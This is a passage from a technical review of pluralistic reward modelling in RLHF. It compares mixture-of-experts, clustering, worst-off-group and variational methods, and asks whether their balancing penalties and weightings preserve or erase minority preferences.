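Wang and colleagues made the missing comparison by training MiCRo's architecture on the same data with three objectives. The first had no penalty, and the second had MiCRo's per-input entropy penalty. The third, their own "sparse" objective, combined a term that encourages decisive routing on each input, an average-use penalty, and a term that discourages correlated predictions.

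Part of the comparison uses SHP, a collection of Reddit answers that Wang and colleagues sorted into academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics. The models had five components and had no access to the topic labels. The other part measures adaptation. After each router was trained on general comparisons, the researchers gave it 50 examples for one of seven RPR criteria and tested how well the model predicted choices under that criterion.

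| Measure | No penalty | MiCRo's penalty | Sparse objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on SHP | 72.9 | 72.6 | 70.2 |
| Share of SHP topics with a component | 0.67 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| RPR after adaptation, 3B Llama model, preference-700K | 53.5 | 53.3 | 72.1 |
| RPR after adaptation, 8B Qwen model, preference-700K | 65.9 | 46.7 | 80.2 |
| RPR after adaptation, 3B Llama model, LMArena data | 78.7 | 76.4 | 79.2 |

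MiCRo's penalty helped in none of these rows. On SHP it barely lowered average accuracy, but fewer topics ended up with a component of their own. That count is fragile because a component's label depends on which inputs the router gives it the most weight for, and when every weight is close to one fifth, tiny differences decide the label. The adaptation scores are firmer evidence, but the harm varies from 0.2 to 19 points, and the largest difference comes from a single pairing of model and data.

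(The RPR figures are not comparable with those of Shen and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' models never see the written criterion, which probably explains why their single model trained on preference-700K scores only 45.2.)

Wang and colleagues applied dropout and random noise to the router in all the multi-component models, including those trained without a penalty, to avoid collapse. The nearly uniform routing they found without a balancing term may depend on these measures.

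They then tried 27 combinations of strengths for the three terms in the sparse objective, with one training run each. This is the only systematic test of penalty strength in a reward model among these studies, and it shows both sides of the average-use penalty:

- With a term for decisive routing and no average-use penalty, all six runs collapsed to a single component.
- With both terms, ten of twelve runs kept every component in use and still routed decisively.
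- With an average-use penalty but no term for decisive routing, all six runs gave every component the same weight on every input.

The last result matters for the choice of formula. An average-use penalty allows decisive routing, but in these runs the penalty alone led to the same routing as a per-input penalty.

Average accuracy would not have revealed the collapse. The six fully collapsed runs scored between 70.2 and 71.4 per cent, while the ten balanced and decisive runs scored between 66.2 and 71.4. Doubling the average-use penalty from 0.5 to 1.0 in Wang and colleagues' preferred setting barely changed accuracy, but the share of a component's highest-weighted inputs that came from its main topic fell from 86 to 67 per cent. Noise between runs may account for much of the difference, because a stronger penalty should also have made use more even, and in this pair of runs use became less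 even.

In one run of the sparse objective with results for each topic, two of the five components specialised in academic questions, which make up 41 per cent of the test data. One apparently specialised in science and the other in the humanities. An equal-use target would encourage splitting the largest group, although here the two parts differed from each other.

Cooking made up 17 per cent of the data and got its own component, which drew 85 per cent of its total weight from cooking questions. Fiction made up 16 per cent, but the component labelled "fiction" got only a third of its weight from fiction questions and 40 per cent from academic ones. It was also the most accurate component on academic and professional questions, so it was more of a generalist. The model still gets a perfect score on the number of topics with a component, because that measure treats cooking and fiction alike.

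This resembles the dilution in the worked example, but there is no matching run without the average-use penalty, so the penalty may not be the cause. In addition, the groups are topics, which the router can identify from the prompt, unlike disagreements between people.

Wang and colleagues ran one test with users, all five of them simulated. Each user was a different weighting of ten existing reward models, and the router adapted to each one from 50 examples. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average with no penalty and by 0.9 with MiCRo's penalty, and it rose by 2.5 with the sparse objective. These users played no part in training the components, so the test measures how well a finished model adapts to an individual, not whether a small group in the training data gets a component.

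### PRISM and the reversed pairs

*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the survey dataset of the same name, goes further than MiCRo and fixes the weights completely in the first stage. Each of its eight components has a weight of one eighth on every comparison. A per-input entropy penalty of unlimited strength would have the same effect. In the second stage, the components stay fixed and a router learns to weight them based on the prompt, with no balancing term.

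Each component gives a response a distribution of scores instead of one number, with a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$. Its probability for choosing $a$ over $b$ is approximately

$$P_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_k(a)-\mu_k(b)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\big(s_k(a)^2+s_k(b)^2\big)}}\right).$$

A large standard deviation pulls the probability toward one half. It also weakens the training signal to the mean, so a component learns little from comparisons it is uncertain about.

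PRISM averaged 79.1 per cent on HelpSteer2 and 83.2 per cent on RPR, about one point above MiCRo on each. The scores that Zhou and colleagues list for MiCRo and the other baselines match those published by Shen and colleagues, so the comparison is probably between two separate studies, which makes a one-point lead weak evidence. On complexity, PRISM scored 74.8 per cent, below both MiCRo and the single model. MiCRo and then PRISM therefore raised the average on HelpSteer2 but lost accuracy on complexity, its rarest criterion. The test is too small to support a conclusion about rare criteria, but the result is a reason to look at them more closely.

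Zhou and colleagues looked for separate preferences by correlating the components' predictions. On RPR the components formed two blocks with strong negative correlations between them. One block was accurate on creative criteria such as humour and storytelling, and the other on rigour and factual accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that PRISM separates conflicting preferences that a single score would average away.

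RPR is an unusual dataset to find this in. GPT-4 Turbo generated it, although Shen and colleagues describe it as human-labelled. Pitis and colleagues designed it so that every criterion has a counterpart that reverses the preference between the same two responses. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is verified nutritional facts and the other is the economic impact on the food industry. Neither response is better without a criterion, and the opposing preferences are equally strong by design.

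Two comparisons suggest that the dataset caused the opposed blocks. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of model on HelpSteer2, with the same fixed weights, the correlations were positive. MiCRo, which uses a different penalty and different components, shows much the same division between creative and factual components on RPR.

The reversals cannot be the whole explanation, however. When the components don't receive the criterion as input, two opposed components with equal weights fit a pair and its reversal no better than two components with no preference, so separating them does not increase the likelihood. Other features of the training must have helped to separate them. Zhou and colleagues deliberately start the components in different directions, and criteria of the same kind favour similar responses across many prompts, which gives a component a consistent pattern to learn.

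Even if PRISM does separate the two sides reliably, RPR tests the case where the equal target is correct, because each side has half of the labels. A more informative experiment would keep all the labels on one side and a ninth of those on the other, for a 90/10 split, and then check whether any component still predicts the rarer side. The original labels would make this easy to score. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report such an experiment.

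A model with eight fixed, equal weights could still recover the minority's preferences. If seven components predicted the majority's choices and one predicted the minority's, the minority would have a weight of 12.5 per cent, close to its true share of 10 per cent. But a model without a minority component would fit the pooled choices equally well, as in the worked example.

The standard deviations add a different risk. Zhou and colleagues want them to measure uncertainty, not disagreement between people. They prove that training raises a component's standard deviation whenever a label contradicts its mean prediction, whether the label came from a careless annotator or from someone with a firm opposite preference. A component that mostly serves the majority can therefore account for minority choices by becoming less certain, even if no other component learns to predict them.

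Zhou and colleagues found that the standard deviations were 25 per cent higher on RewardBench, an unfamiliar test set, than on HelpSteer2, and they cite this as evidence that the standard deviations measure uncertainty. The result supports a link between higher standard deviations and unfamiliar inputs, but it does not show that the model can distinguish uncertainty from disagreement.

PRISM tests equal weights directly only once, at the point of use. Zhou and colleagues trained three chatbots with PRISM's scores, once with the router's weights and once with equal weights, and compared them on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. The chatbots scored 3.8, 6.6 and 20.2 with the router's weights and 2.8, 5.0 and 18.7 with equal weights, so equal weights were worse for overall quality in the finished model. It is unknown whether they were also worse during the first stage, because the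 other experiments varied the number of components and the underlying model but kept the equal weights.

Two of the eight components have the same description because both are best at complexity and verbosity. Every weight is fixed at one eighth, so a surplus component's weight cannot shrink to zero, and duplicates are expected.

### PrefMoE and its hundred annotators

Of the three teams, only Yuan and colleagues used training labels from a crowd with recorded identities. These annotators watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots and chose the better behaviour. The walking and maze tasks have labels from 100 annotators, and the tasks where a robot arm handles objects have labels from 10. Each reward model trains on about 2,000 pairs.

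PrefMoE processes the robot's states and actions with a shared network. Four components then combine the state and action streams in different ways, and a router weights the components based on the whole trajectory. The model averages the four rewards before it applies the Bradley-Terry rule. The training objective also includes an average-use penalty with a strength of 0.01.

Under the reassignment rule from the worked example, a penalty this weak can move a comparison from one component to another only if their losses on it differ by less than about 0.02 nats, even when one component has all the data. That is roughly the difference between giving the observed choice a probability of 0.60 and 0.59. Early in training, when the four components are nearly equally good, the penalty can be enough to keep all of them learning. Once a component predicts some comparisons clearly better than the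 others do, the penalty is too weak to reassign those comparisons.

So the penalty is unlikely to erase a minority that already has a component, but a minority may not get one. Because the router's input is the trajectory and not the annotator, PrefMoE can separate kinds of behaviour that people judge by different standards, but it cannot represent two opposed opinions about the same behaviour.

Yuan and colleagues state that routing collapsed when they removed the penalty, but they give no scores for the collapsed model and tried no other penalty strength. Their case for keeping the penalty is plausible, but we don't know whether a strength of 0.001 or 0.1 would have worked better.

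Their main results are scores for robots trained on the learned rewards. The most useful comparison is with PrefMMT, which is the same model with one component:

| Tasks | Annotators | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (6) | 100 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Mazes (2) | 100 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Handling objects (5) | 10 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The 83.5 is the mean of the six published task scores, although Yuan and colleagues report an average of 84.3. They also write that PrefMMT narrowly won on the medium-sized maze and attribute this to a lack of disagreement among annotators, but the published scores put PrefMoE ahead, 65.1 to 60.4.

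Going from one component to two raised the average walking score by 4.2 points, and going from two to four added another 2.7. Yuan and colleagues suggest that on one task, one component specialised in a stable gait and another in forward progress, but they publish no measurements of this. More components also mean more parameters, and there is no comparison with a single-component model of the same total size, so the gain could come from capacity or from averaging several predictors rather than from specialisation.

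They also reversed a random 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the labels, on top of the disagreement already present. PrefMoE lost about 3.4 points for each additional 10 per cent and PrefMMT about 6.8. At the highest level, PrefMoE kept 88 per cent of its original score and PrefMMT 74 per cent. Averaging over four components is a more likely reason for PrefMoE's smaller loss than the proposed explanation, which is that the router sends pairs with corrupted labels to a general-purpose component. That explanation cannot be right as stated, because the router never receives the label and random reversals don't change the trajectory.

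This robustness has a drawback for minorities. A reward model trained without annotator identities cannot distinguish a consistent minority's choices from random reversals. If it changes little when a tenth of the labels are reversed, it will also change little when a tenth of the people disagree. The experiment rewards that behaviour because the robot's score depends on the benchmark's definition of success, not on the annotators' wishes.

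The experiment on the number of annotators has the same limitation. Yuan and colleagues kept the number of pairs constant and drew the labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people. PrefMMT got worse as the number of annotators grew, while PrefMoE hardly changed, so the gap between them was negligible at 10 annotators and wide at 100. The small gain on the tasks with 10 annotators fits this pattern. These results are reasonable evidence that several components help when labels come from many people. But an annotator who preferred a slow, careful walk to a fast one would count as a source of error here, and PrefMoE would score well by disregarding that preference.

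Yuan and colleagues do not report how well the model predicts each annotator's choices, or the choices of people who often disagree with the majority. They could have measured both, since they could select labels by annotator.

### What higher average accuracy can show

None of the three original papers varies the strength of its penalty, though Yuan and colleagues briefly mention removing theirs, and none reports accuracy by annotator group. Their main evidence is average accuracy or average task scores. Whether an average can show how well a model captures a minority's preferences depends on how well a model could score while ignoring them.

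In the worked example, a model that always predicts option 1 is right 82 per cent of the time. A model that is given each user's group and predicts that group's favourite is right 90 per cent of the time. An average of 86 per cent would show that the model distinguishes between users to some extent, since a model that makes the same predictions for every user can't exceed 82 per cent. A rise from 76 to 80 per cent would not show this, because it could come entirely from better prediction of the majority. For a minority of 5 per cent, the range of averages that would show it shrinks to 4 points, between 86 and 90 per cent.

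On real data, nobody knows the best score a model that ignores groups could reach, because it depends on how consistent people are and how often the groups disagree. The gains of 2 to 3 points on HelpSteer2 could therefore come from better treatment of the common criteria, and the scores by criterion suggest that much of MiCRo's gain comes from this.

The size of MiCRo's lead over the single model also depends on how the average is weighted. The published averages for HelpSteer2 count the five criteria equally, so complexity has a weight of 20 per cent, more than twice its share of the training pairs. If each criterion were weighted by its number of training pairs, the lead would grow from 2.0 to 2.8 points, but only because the criteria on which MiCRo lost accuracy would count for less. Most averages over people or comparisons weight groups by size in this way, which makes losses in a small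 group harder to see.

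## Reward learning that sorts users into groups

Other systems sort people into groups by their past choices, train a reward function for each group, and give every group the same weight regardless of its size. They use these equal weights instead of a routing penalty. This can stop a majority from outvoting a small group, but a learned group that matches no real group of people gets as much weight as one that does.

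### Serving the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known of these methods. Its first stage is a form of expectation-maximization (EM) that assigns each user to the one reward function that gives the highest joint probability to that user's choices, rather than splitting the user between components. The designer chooses the number of groups.

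The second stage trains one chatbot for everybody. At each step, the method estimates how much reward each group gets from the chatbot's current responses, finds the group with the lowest average, and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward. The objective is

$$\max_{q}\ \Big[\min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim q}\, r_u(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q_0),$$

where $q$ is the chatbot, $q_0$ is the chatbot before this training, and $r_u$ is the reward function of group $u$. The last term penalises large departures from $q_0$. The formula contains no group sizes, so a group of 1 per cent has the same claim on the chatbot as a group of 99 per cent.

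The first stage also ignores group size, because it assigns users without the group shares that standard EM uses. In the worked example with one choice per user, every user who picked option 2 would go to the minority's component, and half of them would belong to the majority. With five choices per user, majority users would make up only about 7 per cent of that component.

Chakraborty and colleagues justify separate reward functions with what they call an impossibility result. It concerns the reward a group loses when developers train the chatbot on one pooled reward function instead of the group's own. They prove that this loss is at least a constant times

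$$\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u),$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population and $\epsilon$ measures how far its preferences differ from everyone else's. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice probabilities, which is 0.8 in the worked example. The expression is then 0.72 for the 10 per cent minority and 0.08 for the majority, so the guaranteed loss is nine times as large for the minority.

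Two groups that want different responses have different ideal chatbots. A single chatbot can match at most one of them, so the loss remains even with several reward functions. The worst-off rule changes how the groups share that loss.

### Results with simulated users

In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews for two simulated groups. Eighty per cent of users wanted positive reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. With a single reward function, the model wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority. With the worst-off rule, it wrote reviews that were positive and short. The two preferences were easy to reconcile because a review can be both.

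A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. With two groups of equal size, a single reward model correctly predicted 66.8 per cent of the first group's choices and 70.4 per cent of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the figures were 71.6 and 42.0 per cent, so the model did worse than chance on the minority's choices. The published overall accuracy, which weights the two groups equally, fell from 68.6 to 56.8 per cent. Weighted by group size, it would have risen slightly, to 68.9 per cent.

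The researchers then trained chatbots and asked GPT-4 how often each group would prefer the result to the original chatbot. The table shows average win rates, in per cent, over three pairs of groups:

| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off rule | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| Single reward, A outnumbers B ten to one | 55.0 | 45.4 |

Chakraborty and colleagues describe the clustering only for 60 users split evenly between two groups, where EM had placed every user correctly after four rounds. The worst-off rule should therefore be compared with the single reward trained on equal groups. It gains 1.4 points for one group and 4.3 for the other, but with 50 prompts per pair of groups, differences of that size could be due to chance. The experiments support the claim that a single reward model fails minorities, but they do not test whether EM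 would find a minority of 10 per cent.

### What an invented group does to the final chatbot

Suppose that everyone has the same preferences, but the designer asks for two groups. EM may then fit the second component to noise in a few users' choices. The two components score two candidate chatbots as follows:

| Component | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fitted to noise | 0.4 | 0.5 |
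| Lowest score | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The worst-off rule picks the second chatbot, whatever the noise component's share. Every real user loses 0.3, and nobody receives the gain of 0.1. Averaging the scores by share would pick the second chatbot only if the noise component had more than 75 per cent of the weight.

A surplus component does less harm if it duplicates a real group, because duplicates give the same scores and leave the lowest score unchanged. (If a designer instead averaged the components' scores with equal weights, duplicates of the majority would give the majority extra weight.) An equal-use penalty in the first stage can keep a surplus component in use whether or not it duplicates a real group, so the penalty's effect on the chatbot depends on what that component has learned.

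More components also mean more chances for an error to decide the outcome. Suppose several groups are equally satisfied, and the estimate of each group's reward has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the lowest of four estimates is then 1.03 below the true value, and the lowest of eight is 1.42 below. The chatbot's training will tend to favour the group whose satisfaction the model has most underestimated.

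The rule cannot help a minority that has no component. Under the equal-size constraint in the worked example, both components give option 1 the higher reward, so the chatbot learns to give option 1. The 10 per cent who prefer option 2 are no better off than with a single reward function.

The argument for the worst-off rule is that, without some such weighting, a majority can outvote a real minority even when the majority has very little at stake. Suppose a minority of 10 per cent scores two chatbots 0.1 and 0.8, while the majority scores them 0.9 and 0.8. When the scores are weighted by group size and averaged, the first chatbot wins by 0.82 to 0.80, although choosing the second would lower each majority user's score by only 0.1 and raise each minority user's by 0.7. Any minority smaller than 12.5 per cent would lose this vote. The worst-off rule picks the second chatbot.

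A developer can't tell from the scores whether the low-scoring component represents real people. If the component in the first table represented a real minority, someone who gives priority to the worst off could defend the second chatbot there too. The developer therefore needs evidence that a component represents real people before giving it this much influence.

### When the worst-off group is small

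A real minority can cause a similar problem if its reward function is inaccurate. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that the minority had to make up about 20 per cent of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

They trace the problem to MaxMin-RLHF's use of separate data for each group. The standard bound on the error of a group's reward function is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the bound for its reward function is about ten times the bound for one trained on all 10,000.

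Their remedy is to let groups share features. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, and MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate list of coefficients for each group. SharedRep-RLHF instead writes the reward of group $u$ as

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^{\top} B\,w_u.$$

The matrix $B$ holds a few features learned from everyone's choices, and $w_u$ holds the group's weights on them, which are non-negative and sum to one. With GPT-2, $\phi$ has 768 numbers, so learning a separate reward function for a group means learning 768 coefficients. If there are two shared features and the majority's data help to learn both, the minority's data are mainly needed to learn how to split the weight between them.

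The method works best when the groups' preferences have something in common. Because the weights cannot be negative, a group that wants the opposite of the majority needs a feature pointing the other way, which won't be learned from the majority's choices. Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for each group that depends only on total dataset size. The bound can't hold for very small groups, because a single comparison from a minority would not determine even one weight.

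Their experiments assume that the developer knows every user's group. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority cared 70 per cent about positivity and 30 per cent about brevity. In a mathematics task, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority preferred ones that reasoned through guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score:

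| Minority share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate rewards | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

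Shared features helped the minority at every share up to 10 per cent. At 15 and 20 per cent, separate rewards did better on the mathematics task. The mathematics scores do not rise steadily with more minority data. With separate rewards, the minority did worse at 5 per cent than at 1 per cent, so differences between training runs may account for part of the pattern.

The majority's scores are closer to a test of the invented-group example. With a 1 per cent minority in the film-review task, the majority scored 0.445 with separate rewards and 0.693 with shared features, compared with 0.848 when the true rewards were known. The majority supplied 99 per cent of the data, so a shortage of its own data cannot explain its low scores. The most likely cause is the minority's component, which was inaccurate because it had too little data, and which the worst-off rule allowed to steer the chatbot.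 Unlike in the invented-group example, the minority was real, and it also scored badly.

On a third task, with general chatbot conversations, the majority was the worst-off group. At a minority share of 1 per cent, sharing features raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Sharing features therefore hurt the worst-off group, which both methods are meant to help.

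### Comparing rewards between groups

To find the worst-off group, a method has to compare one group's reward with another's, but people's choices do not provide a common scale. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 1 to every score from one component leaves its predictions unchanged. In the invented-group example, adding 1 to the noise component's scores would raise them to 1.4 and 1.5. The majority would then have the lowest score for both chatbots, and the rule would pick the first chatbot instead.

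Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge this ambiguity in the conference version of *SharedRep-RLHF* and rely on the linear formula to resolve it, since that formula has no free constant. But the zero point then depends on how the language model represents responses. Shifting every $\phi(x,y)$ by the same amount would leave all predicted choices unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off.

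Mukherjee and colleagues also state that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal chatbot has the highest entropy, which means it spreads its probability most evenly over possible responses. This cannot hold for every choice of zero point, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group counts as worst off but leaves that group's ideal chatbot unchanged. When it does hold, the rule tends to favour groups whose reward functions distinguish least between responses. A component fitted to random choices, with enough regularisation to prevent overfitting, would look like such a group.

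### Equal attention for each cluster

Another way to give groups equal influence is to train a reward model for each one without combining the models. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) calls its version PA-RLHF. It describes each rater by the average embedding of the responses they preferred, together with a number for response length, and sorts the raters into three clusters with k-means. It then trains a separate reward model on each cluster, so a large cluster cannot affect a small cluster's model.

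They tested it on 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, of whom 20 preferred concise responses, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9 per cent with a single reward model to 67.9 per cent with three, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The test set had only 15 raters and about 80 comparisons per group, so the gain in overall accuracy is much better established than the narrower gap.

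Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority and the other two minorities, but all three have the same number of raters, so group size cannot explain why the single model worked better for one of them. The equal groups also suit k-means, which is biased towards clusters of equal size. That bias could have been a problem if the minorities had been smaller than the majority.

They report that the clusters matched the true groups with an adjusted Rand index of 0.443. The index counts pairs of raters:

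$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{M - E}.$$

$S$ is the number of pairs that are together in both the true groups and the clusters, and $E$ is the number expected by chance, given the sizes of the groups and clusters. $M$ is the average of the number of pairs together in the true groups and the number together in the clusters. A perfect match scores 1, and random assignment scores about 0.

Very different errors can produce similar middling scores. With 60 raters in three equal groups and three equal clusters, the index is 0.47 if 48 raters are in the right cluster and the errors are spread evenly. It is 0.48 if one group has its own cluster and the other two groups are thoroughly mixed. A method can also score high without identifying a small group. For groups of 45, 45 and 10 people, a method that finds the two large groups and divides the small one equally between them scores 0.81.

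Including length as a feature makes this test easier, because length largely defines the groups. Concise responses had 20 to 35 words, technical ones 40 to 60 and detailed ones 60 to 90. But Gopinadh and colleagues rescaled every feature to the same variance, so length was only one of 385 equally weighted numbers. This may be why the match was only moderate. Sorting raters by length alone might have worked better. On real data, a developer would not know which feature separates the groups, and k-means could just as easily split people by the topics they ask about.

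In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Fu, Pang and Kawahara use EM to sort people who rated emotional-support conversations into two clusters, which they call the majority and the minority. To compare the two kinds of user, they defined minority users as those who gave high ratings at most 60 per cent of the time. These users accounted for 18.6 per cent of conversations.

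Under that definition, a harsh rater with ordinary preferences belongs to the minority. The majority gave high ratings to 94 per cent of messages that addressed feelings and 91 per cent of messages that asked questions or offered information and advice. For the minority, the figures were 44 and 33 per cent. The groups therefore differ mainly in how generously they rate, although the minority also shows a stronger preference for emotional support. Pairwise comparisons avoid confusing harshness with preference, because a person's harshness affects both responses equally.

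### Lending data to small clusters

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose PREC, which gives each cluster of users its own robot controller. They simulated 30 users who labelled short clips of robot movement as good or bad. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as energy efficiency, posture and a regular gait. PREC first trains a shared network on the movements without labels, then uses EM to sort users into clusters and fit a reward function for each.

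A cluster with few users may have too little data to learn from. PREC therefore trains every reward function on all users, with a weight of 1 for its own members and 0.05 for everyone else. Kim and colleagues call this a leak. They prove that, when cluster shares are fixed, each round of training improves a single objective or leaves it unchanged, but the proof does not show that small clusters remain distinct.

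If a cluster contains a fraction $p$ of the users, and everyone supplies the same number of labels, the part of its training weight that comes from outsiders is

$$\frac{0.05\,(1-p)}{p + 0.05\,(1-p)}.$$

The table applies this to the worked example, where members choose option 1 with probability 0.1 and outsiders with probability 0.9:

| Cluster's share of users | Weight from outsiders | Component's prediction for option 1 |
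|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.23 |
| 10% | 31% | 0.35 |
| 5% | 49% | 0.49 |
| 3.3% (one user in 30) | 59% | 0.57 |

A small leak can therefore erase a small group's preferences. If the group's share is below about 4.8 per cent, outsiders have more weight than members, and the component favours the majority's option. Recruiting more users does not help if the group's share stays the same, because the leak has the same influence with 30 users as with 30,000. A Dirichlet prior, by contrast, has less influence on a real group's share as data accumulate.

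The leak also lets empty clusters continue training. If a cluster loses all its members, every user has the same weight in its training, so its reward function becomes the one that would be learned by treating the whole population as a single group. Users whose preferences are close to the average can then be assigned to it, whether or not they form a distinct group.

Kim and colleagues judged the leak by how well the controllers served the worst-off 30 per cent of users, which is nine people, not by how distinct the clusters remained. With the shared network, adding the leak improved this score for all four simulated robots, by between 0.009 and 0.117. Without the shared network, it improved the score for two robots and lowered it for the other two. Because the score is an average over nine people, it could miss harm to a cluster of one or two.

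PREC's clusters matched users' true preferences better than those of several simpler methods, especially with five clusters. Its silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.54, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative. But the developer chooses the number of clusters, and Kim and colleagues recommend basing that choice partly on how many controllers a company can afford to test. In some of their experiments, preferences varied continuously, so there was no true number of groups to find.

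An invented group does less damage here than under the worst-off rule because each cluster has its own controller, so a reward function fitted to noise affects only the users in that cluster. The company also has to test an extra controller that serves no distinct preference.

### When developers know the groups

*PAFO* avoids clustering by assuming that developers know each user's group during training. It first trains a personalised reward model on all users and treats this model as the majority's specialist. For each minority, it then trains a copy further on that group's data to make a specialist. Finally, it trains a single model to match each group's specialist on that group's comparisons. The finished model receives a user's identity and past choices, but no group label.

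The researchers tested it on two datasets. In PersonalLLM, the minority was the 15 per cent of users whose preferences had the least support in the population. In DSP, three types of preference belonged to 5 per cent of users each, and two others belonged to 25 and 60 per cent. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Method | PersonalLLM minority / majority | DSP minority / majority |
|---|---|---|
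| Single reward model | 56.7 / 87.9 | 31.5 / 78.8 |
| Personalised model | 70.3 / 89.3 | 69.7 / 78.4 |
| Personalised, extra weight on minority data | 73.3 / 90.1 | 72.7 / 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 / 91.1 | 74.5 / 78.7 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7 / 74.5 | 82.7 / 49.4 |

PAFO improved on the personalised model for both groups, so a method can help a minority without reducing accuracy for the majority. But PAFO's lead over giving minority data more weight is small. The PersonalLLM figures are consistent with 300 minority comparisons in the test set, in which case the lead there would be five comparisons. Even with known groups, its single finished model closed only about 29 per cent of the gap between the personalised model and the minority specialist on PersonalLLM, and 37 per cent on DSP.

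Even when the labels are known, people in the same group may not share preferences. The PersonalLLM minority consists of people with uncommon preferences, who may have little in common with one another. The specialist's high accuracy suggests that they share something, or that it uses their individual histories well. But average accuracy could be high even if neither specialist has learned the preferences of a few of these people.

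## Reward learning without fixed groups

Methods that sort users into groups need a set number of groups, which the designer usually has to guess. Some methods avoid the guess by giving each user a position in a continuous space. Others disregard individual users and match the proportion of annotators on each side of a disagreement. These designs have no equal-use penalty, but they can lose a small group's preferences in other ways.

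### A variable for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL). An encoder network converts a few of a user's choices into a list of numbers, $z$, that summarises them. The reward function takes $z$ as input along with the prompt and the response, so it can score the same response high for one user and low for another.

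The encoder outputs a bell-shaped distribution of plausible values for $z$, written $q(z \mid D_u)$, where $D_u$ is the set of choices by user $u$. For each user, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,a,z) - r(x,b,z)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

where $a$ is the response the user chose and $b$ the one they rejected. The first term rewards good predictions. The second penalises any difference between the user's distribution and a standard bell curve, which is the same for everybody. If $z$ is a single number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + s^2 - \log s^2 - 1)$, which is zero only when $\mu = 0$ and $s = 1$.

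VPL's penalty discourages the encoder from memorising each user's choices, but it also pulls all users toward one common distribution, even if they disagree. An equal-use penalty has the opposite effect: it can spread users over several components even if they all want the same thing. If every user ends up with the same distribution, $z$ carries no information and the model becomes a single reward function. Researchers call this posterior collapse, and it is the counterpart of the collapse among experts that equal-use penalties were meant to prevent.

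The penalty for giving a user a distinct $z$ does not depend on the size of the user's group. If the encoder leaves majority users at the common distribution and moves minority users to a mean of 3, each minority user incurs a penalty of 4.5 nats, whether the minority is 10 per cent of users or 1 per cent. In the worked example, replacing the pooled prediction with the minority's own improves the fit by 1.24 nats per choice. With $\beta = 1$ and the fit summed over all of a user's choices, the improvement would exceed the penalty after about four choices. Under an average-use penalty, by contrast, smaller groups are easier to erase.

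### Why the variable collapses

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report the first clear evidence of posterior collapse in preference learning. They simulated users from GPT-4's scores for chatbot responses, with each user preferring whichever response scored higher on one quality. One dataset had two types of user, who valued helpfulness or honesty, and the other added types who valued instruction-following or truthfulness. With four types, VPL's encoder gave every user practically the same mean at every penalty strength they tried, and the model predicted choices no better than a single reward function.

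The penalty's strength does not explain this. The values of $\beta$ ranged from 0.0000003 to 0.00003, so even at the largest value, a divergence of 4.5 nats would lower the objective by only about 0.0001. On the data with two types, the variable collapsed at the weakest penalty but stayed active at one ten times as strong.

Kim and Kim's own explanation is that $z$ is unreliable early in training, because choices are noisy and long texts are hard to compress. The reward function can already make reasonably good predictions from the prompt and the responses, so it learns to ignore $z$. After that, only the penalty acts on the encoder, and even a tiny penalty moves every user to the common distribution. Surplus components that fit equally well are just as sensitive to a tiny equal-use penalty.

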